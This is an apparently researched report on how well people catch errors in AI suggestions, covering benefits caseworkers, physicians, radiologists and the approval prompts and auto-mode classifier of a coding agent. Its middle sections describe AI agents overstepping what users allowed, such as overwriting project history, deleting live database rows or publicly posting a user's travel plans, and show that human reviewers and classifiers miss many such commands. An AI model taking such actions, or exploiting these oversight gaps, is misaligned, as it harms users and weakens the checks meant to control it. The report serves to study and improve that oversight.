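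Caseworkers' accuracy may keep rising with the chatbot's instead of reaching a plateau. In a straight line fitted to the same data in the paper's appendix, each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.565 points to the caseworkers' accuracy. That line predicts scores of 57%, 71% and 77% for the three groups, and the actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%. Caseworkers would then be improving a little over half as fast as the chatbot, so the gap would widen as the chatbot gets better. This matters to an office deciding whether to pay for a more accurate tool, because on a true plateau the extra accuracy would be wasted.

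The caseworkers accepted roughly the same share of suggestions whatever their quality, so one would expect a steady slope. Their rate of agreement with the chatbot did not change significantly with its accuracy or over the course of the test. How often someone had accepted earlier suggestions did predict whether they would accept the next one.

Participants also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. At the end, they estimated on average that 76% of its suggestions had been correct. The correlation between these estimates and the true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Caseworkers whose chatbot had made 21 mistakes rated it about as accurate as those whose chatbot had made none. Among participants who passed the attention check, the correlation was still no higher than 0.13.

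There are two reasons to expect a low figure here. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they had little to learn from, whereas a caseworker in an office eventually sees some claims refused. Also, more than half of those with a chatbot had one that was at least 96% accurate, which left less variation to detect. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a reviewer who misses most errors can still notice that a tool is bad and stop using it, at least when the errors are spread across many different rules, as they were here.

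Caseworkers who believed the chatbot was accurate scored higher than those who doubted it. Beck and colleagues found the reverse for emissions figures, where sceptics did better. The two results are compatible because most of the emissions figures that counted were wrong, while most of the chatbot's suggestions were right, and even its worst version was about as accurate as a caseworker working alone. Sceptics in the emissions study and believers in the chatbot study could therefore do better without being good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

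Gosciak and colleagues consider ignoring correct suggestions a much larger problem than following wrong ones, at least if chatbots keep improving. They are right in terms of the number of answers lost. A caseworker can lose at most one answer in 50 by following a chatbot that is 98% accurate, and the participants lost more than one in five by not following it. This implies that caseworkers should trust the chatbot more, but those who can't tell good suggestions from bad would then also follow more of the bad ones.

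### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI drafting tool with Colorado's labour department. Unlike the caseworkers, who had nothing to check a suggestion against, the Colorado officials had the whole claim on their screens.

These officials, called adjudicators, decide whether someone who has lost or left a job qualifies for unemployment benefits. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. The tool first suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects some of the topics and can add instructions. The tool then drafts the questions, each in its own text box, and the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds questions before finalising the questionnaire. In form-filling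 terms, each drafted question is a suggestion and the adjudicator is the reviewer.

Eight adjudicators worked on a sample of 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. The trial produced 788 drafts. The department's quality assurance staff compared drafts for the same claim side by side, without knowing who or what had written them.

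The tool made no clear difference to speed or quality. Adjudicators finished four seconds sooner on average, a difference well within chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and without it. The questionnaires grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which means slightly more work for the people who have to answer them.

All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved time, but the trial did not find that it sped up decisions. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the work, describes the project as one that measured whether the tool worked, and then refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions".

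An agency that had compared the new drafts only with its own past work would also have been misled into crediting the tool for better questionnaires. The quality team tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that adjudicators had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, although with only 90 comparisons this could be chance. But the team also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without any AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because someone was watching.

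#### What the edits show

Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost completely 1% of the time. In the remaining cases they edited it, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. Unlike in the caseworker experiment, human review improved the AI's output.

The likely reason is that the adjudicators were better at the task than the model. The quality team preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. The tool ran on small versions of Meta's Llama 3, partly because claims data could not leave the state's systems, and the team might prefer a newer model's drafts. Faults in a draft question are also easier to spot than a wrong rule, because an adjudicator can see that a question is vague or irrelevant by reading it alongside the claim.

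Magesh and colleagues' conclusion that there was little evidence of automation bias seems too strong. They planted no errors, so they could not count how many the adjudicators missed. An adjudicator can also edit a draft without checking it, for example by improving the wording of a question but leaving in the wrong date for the incident. The 22% doesn't show carelessness either, since some drafts may have needed no changes. The edits show that people engaged with the drafts, which a click on a submit button would not show, but they don't provide a detection rate.

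The tool may have helped some people more than others. Two adjudicators said it often pointed them to topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', but with the tool the gap disappeared. This evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers chose based on their answers to a survey after the trial. If the result held for more people, it would be a good reason to give such a tool to new staff during a backlog.

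### Physicians and planted errors

Unlike the Colorado trial, some medical studies have planted errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

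Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

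The loss on the affected cases may well have been larger than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. Also, only about 70% of the physicians in each group looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

The trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. The course evidently didn't give complete protection, and a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether a nudge would help physicians who already had AI training. Finding out whether the course helped at all would require a comparison group of untrained physicians.

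The trial was small. *Trust or Verify?*, its plan in the AEA RCT Registry, set a target of 25 physicians per group, though this was expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points.

#### The missing unaided group

Both groups in this trial had AI advice, so the 14 points measure the difference between good advice and partly bad advice. They don't show that physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

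The caseworker experiment shows how much this can matter. On the 35 questions, the gap between right and wrong suggestions was 54 points. About 35 of those points came from the benefit of right suggestions, and only 19 or 20 from the harm of wrong ones. If the physicians were like the caseworkers, much of their 14-point difference came from missing the benefit of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

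Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, included an unaided group but no planted errors. They gave 50 American physicians up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76% and those with only their usual resources 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians with access to it had good advice but made little use of it, which looks like the same underreliance seen in the caseworkers.

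The results of the two trials, 73.3% with planted errors and 74% with no AI, are close but can't be meaningfully compared, because the physicians, their training and the time limits all differed. The trial with planted errors had no group working without AI. A trial with such a group might find that wrong suggestions do considerable harm or almost none.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

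Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the Pakistani trial, which is that wrong information from any source has this effect. In outline, the argument is:

1. Physicians who received wrong recommendations made more mistakes than physicians who received right ones.
2. People who receive wrong information generally make more mistakes, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a referral letter.
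3. Automation bias means following advice because a machine gave it, or at least more readily than one would follow the same advice from elsewhere.
4. The trial varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from, so it can't show automation bias.

Evidence from clerical work supports the second step well. The verifiers at statistical agencies who left half or more of the wrong codes unchanged were checking other people's codes, not a machine's. Many participants in AbdElazim and colleagues' experiment also changed their answers to match a human expert's.

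The third step depends on how automation bias is defined. Under the broader definition used for form filling, following a suggestion without checking it is automation bias even if a colleague's note would have had the same effect. The objection then doesn't apply, but the term explains less because it no longer identifies anything particular to machines.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to give another group of physicians exactly the same wrong recommendations, in the same words, and attribute them to a human specialist. They would need a group with right recommendations from the specialist as well, because physicians might simply pay more attention to one source than the other. The part of the effect that is due to automation would be:

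(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

If the difference between the two differences were about zero, a colleague would have misled the physicians as easily as the AI did. A fifth group without any advice would show how much of each difference was due to harm from the advice. Five groups of 22 physicians, the group size in the original trial, would require 110 physicians. The study would probably need more, because a difference between two differences is harder to measure precisely than a single difference.

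Whether reviewers defer to machines in particular or to any answer already on the form affects how the office should respond, though not the estimate of how many errors get past them. In the first case, warning them about AI might help. In the second, the office would do better to have them look at the documents before they see any answer, and having a junior colleague fill in the form instead of the software would not solve the problem.

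### Experience as protection

Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' accuracy, but an older experiment with radiologists found that experience gave more protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

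| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the rating right, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. This table doesn't include unaided readings, so the drops in accuracy again combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

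The difference between radiologists and caseworkers may come from the kind of experience they have. A radiologist who reads mammograms for years practises the same judgement that the test measured. The caseworkers deal with a dozen or more programs, and they said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they meet with clients. A caseworker may work for four years without seeing a case about deducting child support, for example. By this reasoning, a caseworker's experience should protect her best on the fields she fills in every day. Those are also the easy fields, where a wrong suggestion can reduce accuracy the most because she would usually be right without it.

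### Artificial error rates

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. It was wrong up to 47% of the time for the caseworkers, 30% for the radiologists and 50% for the physicians. The overall scores depend on those rates, so they don't predict how an office would do with its own software. The effect of a single right or wrong suggestion applies better to other settings, and an office can combine it with its own software's error rate. On the caseworkers' easy questions, for example, a chatbot that was right 98% of the time would raise accuracy from 75% to about 84%, even after counting the harm from its wrong answers.

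In the caseworker experiment, the experts selected the most plausible wrong answer the models had produced. Ordinary errors are sometimes less convincing, so an average one may do less harm.

A calculation like this assumes that people treat wrong suggestions the same way when they are rare. Gosciak and colleagues found no evidence against this. Some of their participants saw only one wrong suggestion, at question 43 or 44, after only correct ones, and overall the chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on how people answered a given question. But the experiment was a single sitting of 45 questions, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians' vigilance may decline over time if AI models rarely make errors.

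If that happened to the caseworkers, right suggestions would help them more and wrong ones would hurt them more. In the extreme case, a caseworker copies every suggestion. She then does better with the software whenever it is more accurate than she is, so her break-even on the easy questions falls from 81% to 75%, her unaided accuracy. Complete trust looks like an improvement by that measure, but it also reduces her detection rate to zero, and the office would see only that her accuracy had gone up.

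## An experiment on approval prompts, with usage data

Many participants in those experiments saw a wrong suggestion every few minutes. A caseworker with good software might see one a day, after approving hundreds of correct values. Programmers who use coding agents already work in roughly that situation.

A coding agent is an AI program that carries out programming tasks on someone's computer. To fix a bug, it may read and edit files, install software and run tests, much of this by issuing commands. Some commands can do damage, such as deleting a folder or sending a password file to a website. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default showed the user each command and waited for permission to run it. Each prompt is a small submission gate, but a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of them a day, compared with one per application for a caseworker.

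### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

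The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode, in which an automated classifier blocks commands it labels dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

If Operator's users had caught 13.6% of the errors they were asked about, its confirmations would have stopped about one in eight errors, not the 90% OpenAI estimated.

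### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone would catch 937 and the person alone would catch 143. Together they would catch 943, six more than the classifier alone.

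People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. At their average refusal rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were presumably less obvious, and so harder for people to catch too.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands this one would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on deliberately ambiguous requests,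 auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, so the 89% applies only to plain dangers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person should be most useful in these cases, because users know what they meant. The 1,053 testers had little chance to show that advantage, since the project wasn't theirs and the planted commands were presumably dangerous whatever anyone had asked for.

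### How much of the failure was fatigue

The fall in refusals mentioned earlier, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, comes from this experiment, in which the classifier's rate stayed flat. The low-prevalence effect would also predict a decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

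Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept catching dangerous commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143.

Some participants may not have understood the commands. Others may have assumed that a practice environment contained nothing worth protecting, in which case approving was not especially careless. A programmer whose own files were at risk would have had more reason to read the commands. A comparison group told to watch for dangerous commands would have helped, because any they still approved would suggest a lack of knowledge more than a lack of attention.

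Surveys suggest that inattention is also common among people working on real projects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission prompts, in which they could choose several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. They should have refused far more if half of them had read every prompt carefully, so either the practitioners overrate their own care or the testers were less careful.

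People who check one thing carefully may approve another with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

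Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show cause and effect. Still, it gives little support to the idea behind the AI Act's awareness requirement, that people who know about a bias will guard against it.

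### Approval rates and detection rates

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its figure in March was 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but an approval rate alone can't show that.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only that command, approves 99.9% of prompts. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and refuses nothing else approves 99.99%, and one who never looks approves 100%. These approval rates are almost the same, and all are higher than that of real users, who refuse about 30 commands in 1,000, probably far more than are dangerous. In many of those cases, the programmer may just want the job done another way.

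The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because people may have become less careful or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. The approval rate also covers only commands that triggered a prompt, and many users have switched some prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

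For some tasks, Claude first presents a plan of what it intends to do. Users reject 39% of these plans, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic infers, probably correctly, that people scrutinise plans more than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. Plans and displays of file changes give the most.

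But people also reject plans because a plan gives them more to disagree about. There may be several reasonable ways to reorganise a program, and a user may reject a plan only because they want the second step done first. Nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users approved, so 39% is not a detection rate either.

Someone can also engage closely with an agent's proposal and still adopt its judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked on a statistical problem with a coding agent. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the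 agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Similarly, when a field calls for judgement, such as whether a lodger belongs to the household, the caseworker might read the software's reasoning, find it sensible and later remember the conclusion as her own.

### An independent experiment with a higher rate

No outside group seems to have repeated Anthropic's test, but a smaller independent experiment produced a very different number. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

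One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

Almost everything about the set-up made checking easier than in Anthropic's study. Seven in 18 actions were out of bounds, compared with one in a whole session. People spent about 142 seconds in total on their decisions, too little time to get tired. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including any recipient or amount, and participants knew the day's goals, so they could check each action against them.

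The two studies also count different things as errors. In Yan's experiment, 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. The 40% of overreach that people allowed therefore includes actions they noticed and didn't object to, as well as actions they missed.

A second group of 44 people saw only ten of the actions, because a model had already cleared the other eight. The ten included all seven that overstepped, and people blocked 53.9% of those, so having fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter. Automatically refusing everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. Asking a person let most of the necessary actions through, but also nearly half of the overreach.

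### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm (on the level of deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

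These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some programmers switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each command by hand when a session touches live systems. If many programmers do this, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if people were better than the classifier at preventing it.

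Looking only at flagged sessions may also distort the comparison. If a blocked command is enough to flag a session, the auto mode group will include more sessions where nothing bad happened, which lowers its percentage. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag in each mode.

Anthropic was evaluating its own feature and had a commercial reason to like the result. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a replication, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be explained by slightly favourable analysis. Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's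 separate claims about prompt injection.

### Commands and form fields

The text of a command may not show what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. People should do better with forms in this respect, because the caseworker can read the household size of four, and the hospital letter that contradicts it is in the family's papers.

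But the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who understood them, whereas a household size of four looks fine even when it is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some had made only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it. Many errors on a pre-filled form are hidden in the same way.

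The form's layout also matters. A caseworker who reviews a finished form once is more like a programmer reading a plan, because the review is her task at that moment and not an interruption. A form with an Accept button beside each of 40 fields is more like a session of permission prompts, and she would reach her 50th decision early in the second application of the day. Her detection rate may not fall to 5% at that point, but the experiment gives reason not to assume that more clicks mean more checking.

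### Automatic checks as the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *PSA* (Hall, 2026), an article on the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

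People still make some of the decisions. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6%, unless people check much better when they choose when to review, which may well be true. The Gusto engineer switches to manual approval for sensitive work on systems he is responsible for because he expects that something could go wrong, and the testers had no such reason to be alert. But nobody has measured how many dangerous commands he would catch.

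Two other customers in Vorwerck's account manually check anything that goes to other people, such as a message or comments on a colleague's code. One of them said he doesn't like Claude to act on his behalf when he communicates with another person. Like consent to sharing data, this preference is a reason to keep the final click even if he never catches an error.

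## What records from deployed systems show

Software in everyday use can log which suggestions people accepted and which they changed, but the log doesn't show which suggestions were wrong. In the invented benefits case, it would show that the caseworker changed two of the 36 suggestions, the birth date and the rent. It wouldn't show that changing the birth date fixed an error, that changing the rent introduced one, or that two of the 34 values she left alone were wrong. Someone studying the log might think she was a careful reviewer who had caught the software's only two mistakes.

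Working out her detection rate takes three values for each field: the one the software suggested, the one she submitted and the correct one. The log contains the first two. Somebody has to fill in the form again from the family's documents to get the third, ideally without seeing the other two.

### Nava's Form-Filling Assistant

Nava's assistant is the closest real equivalent of the invented case. A caseworker starts by giving the agent a client's name and the web address of an application, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’*. In Riverside County, the agent could get basic demographic facts from the county's case management system, but not everything a form might ask, so the caseworker or the client has to supply some answers.

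The caseworker can skip the agent's opening questions about missing information for now. The agent may pause later to ask a specific question, such as whether the client's employment has changed in the last year, which might well bring up the mother's lost shift. When it finishes, it lists any fields that are still missing or incomplete. The caseworker can press Stop at any time, or press "Take control" and type in the form herself. The agent then continues from her changes.

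Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* explains the limits the developers set on the agent. The agent may not decide whether someone is eligible, though it may question an oddity, such as a man over 70 applying for pregnancy-related support. It also may not submit the application. The agent could technically have done so, but the team left submission to the caseworker and the client "to preserve trust and accountability". Christine Wilkes, a product manager at Nava, also gave Route Fifty the more practical reason that many application forms include a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated software. This reason doesn't depend on the caseworker catching errors, because she can pass a CAPTCHA without reading any of the fields.

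Caseworkers did catch at least one systematic error. When a client had a mailing address on file, the assistant initially answered "No" to a question about whether the client was homeless. People without a home can still get mail, for example at a relative's house, and caseworkers told Nava that the assumption was wrong. The mistake was easy to miss because the answer looked consistent with the address. Here reviewers noticed a faulty pattern and got the developers to deal with it, which is one of the better arguments for having reviewers. But Nava Labs doesn't report how many times the same answer had already gone unnoticed.

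#### The 2026 pilot

According to Nava's project page, the pilot ran from February to June 2026, and 20 Riverside County staff in public-facing roles used the assistant to fill in applications with real families. Staff seem to have liked it. In usability tests before the pilot, they reported significant time savings, and in March one of them told Route Fifty that it left more time to talk with clients. These impressions are useful, but they don't establish how accurate the applications were.

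The team's planned evaluation included accuracy, consistency and appropriate oversight, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*, an account of a 2025 conference session. Nava Labs (2026) announced a webinar on the pilot's results for 27 August. In early December, Nava's index of publications, *Artificial intelligence*, listed that webinar but no written report of the results. Nava's written accounts of the assistant give no detection rate and don't mention anyone rechecking submitted applications. The experiment inspired by Nava's chatbot measured the effect of wrong suggestions, but it used multiple-choice questions and a different tool.

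Nava counts how often caseworkers press Stop or Take control, and treats the counts as signals of trust and accuracy. These counts are hard to interpret. Nava says a caseworker may need to pause the agent because a client has asked a question, the agent is behaving oddly or the system has hit an error. A low count could mean that the agent is accurate or that caseworkers have stopped paying attention.

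Nava could probably find out which. Its software can record the agent's browser sessions for debugging and auditing, so someone could redo a sample of the applications from the families' documents and compare the results. That would mean handling sensitive papers again, presumably with the families' permission.

### A recheck of a voice agent's forms

Hippocratic AI, a healthcare company, has published the kind of recheck missing from the Nava pilot. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's voice agent, Polaris, fills in forms from what patients say by phone. During the call, one component works out which scripted question the patient is answering and proposes a value. After the call, another reads the whole transcript and proposes its own values. A last step chooses between the two or marks the field as unresolved.

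No office reviewer approves these forms before they take effect. For high-stakes fields such as names, phone numbers, medication names and dates, the agent repeats the value to the patient and records it only if the patient confirms it. Patients can check these values easily because they know their own phone numbers, which a caseworker would have to look up.

In two periods in late 2025, human experts rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls, sampled to cover different uses and both long and short conversations. They corrected 0.117% of fields in the first period (about one in 850) and 0.17% in the second (about one in 590). They corrected at least one field in 0.58% of calls in the first period and 0.44% in the second. If the forms were equally long in both periods, calls with errors had nearly twice as many wrong fields on average in the second period as in the first.

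The company attributes 60% of the calls with errors to speech recognition or faults in the application's setup, and 40% to the form-filling model. It reports a form-filling error rate of 15% for its main conversation model alone and 0.5% for the full system, so the additional components seem to have removed most of the errors before any human review.

#### Why the true rate is probably higher

The experts who recheck the fields are reviewers too, and they can miss errors for the same reasons as anyone else. If they never change a right value, then:

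true error rate = share of fields corrected / share of errors the experts find

Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the second share. The table shows what the true rate would be under three assumptions.

| Share of errors the experts find | True rate, first period | True rate, second period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.117% | 0.17% |
| 50% (Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb) | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| 27% (players of the search game, for the rarest items) | 0.43% | 0.63% |

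The last row is a pessimistic guess, because looking for illegal items in pictures is a different job. Even so, 0.63% would mean only about one wrong value in every four forms of 40 fields each. The recheck is therefore decent evidence that the forms are accurate, although the company was checking its own product.

The published rates are lower bounds only if the experts rarely changed values that were already right. With one error in several hundred fields, wrongly changing just one right value in 1,000 would account for most of the corrections in the first period. Verifiers at the US National Center for Health Statistics almost never changed a correct code when they could see it, so missed errors are probably the larger problem.

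A benefits office that handled 1,000 applications a month could copy the method by rechecking 2.5% of them, or 25 forms with 1,000 fields in total. In the top row of the earlier 40-field table, the software makes two errors per form and the reviewer fixes half of them. At that error rate, the software would have made about 50 wrong suggestions on the 25 forms. If the office had kept the original suggestions, it could estimate its reviewers' detection rate to within about 14 percentage points, assuming the errors were independent. With software as accurate as Polaris, the same sample would contain only one or two errors, too few to estimate the rate, and the office would have to recheck far more forms or plant some errors.

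### Checks that reviewers could skip

A Portuguese program that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements, such as new windows or solar panels, used AI to mark which checks its reviewers could skip. The program had received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the documents, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. It marked an item "No Verification Needed" if the invoice matched the form and flagged it for a manual check if they differed.

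In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields, roughly 76% of the verifications needed no manual review. This figure includes both correct verifications and wrong ones that a reviewer could easily interpret, such as a misplaced digit, so it does not measure accuracy. Reviewers have to look at a misplaced digit to notice it, and they have little reason to look when an item is labeled as needing no verification. People checking emissions figures missed 18% of altered digits even though finding errors was their whole task.

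The system's outputs were accurate in 88% of cases. Marques and colleagues sort the errors into four types.

| Type of error | What went wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minor error | A misspelling, wrong capital letters or an obvious false alert | The reviewer loses a few seconds |
| False negative | The system flagged a problem that didn't exist | The reviewer does an unnecessary check |
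| False positive | The system failed to detect a real error | The program may pay a claim it should refuse |
| Reading error | The model couldn't read or process a file | The reviewer has to read it |

Most errors were minor or easy to identify, and the paper calls false positives and reading errors rare. False positives matter most for oversight because the system gives the reviewer no warning. The test applications had about 35 fields each, so at 76%, reviewers could skip some 2.1 million checks across the program. If one in 1,000 of those checks would have caught a real discrepancy, about 2,100 discrepancies would go through.

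Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20% after the system was introduced, much less than a 76% cut in manual checks might suggest. The gain was smaller partly because reviewers had other work to do on each application. Some also lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, usually minor ones or false alerts. Experienced reviewers who found it useful estimated time savings of up to 40%.

Appeals also fell, from 25.8% of applicants to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues suggest that reviewers were making fewer mistakes, which may be right. But appeals could also fall if the system missed more errors, because someone who receives money due to an overlooked mismatch has no reason to complain. The applications themselves may also have differed, since the comparison is between earlier and later decisions in the same program.

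#### Summaries that came back almost unchanged

Marques and colleagues also used GPT-4o to summarise companies' applications for money to expand abroad, each more than 50 pages long. They measured how similar its summaries were to the reviewers' own, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.77 for 50 old applications that people had reviewed without AI, and 0.99 for 11 new ones that they reviewed with the AI's help. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

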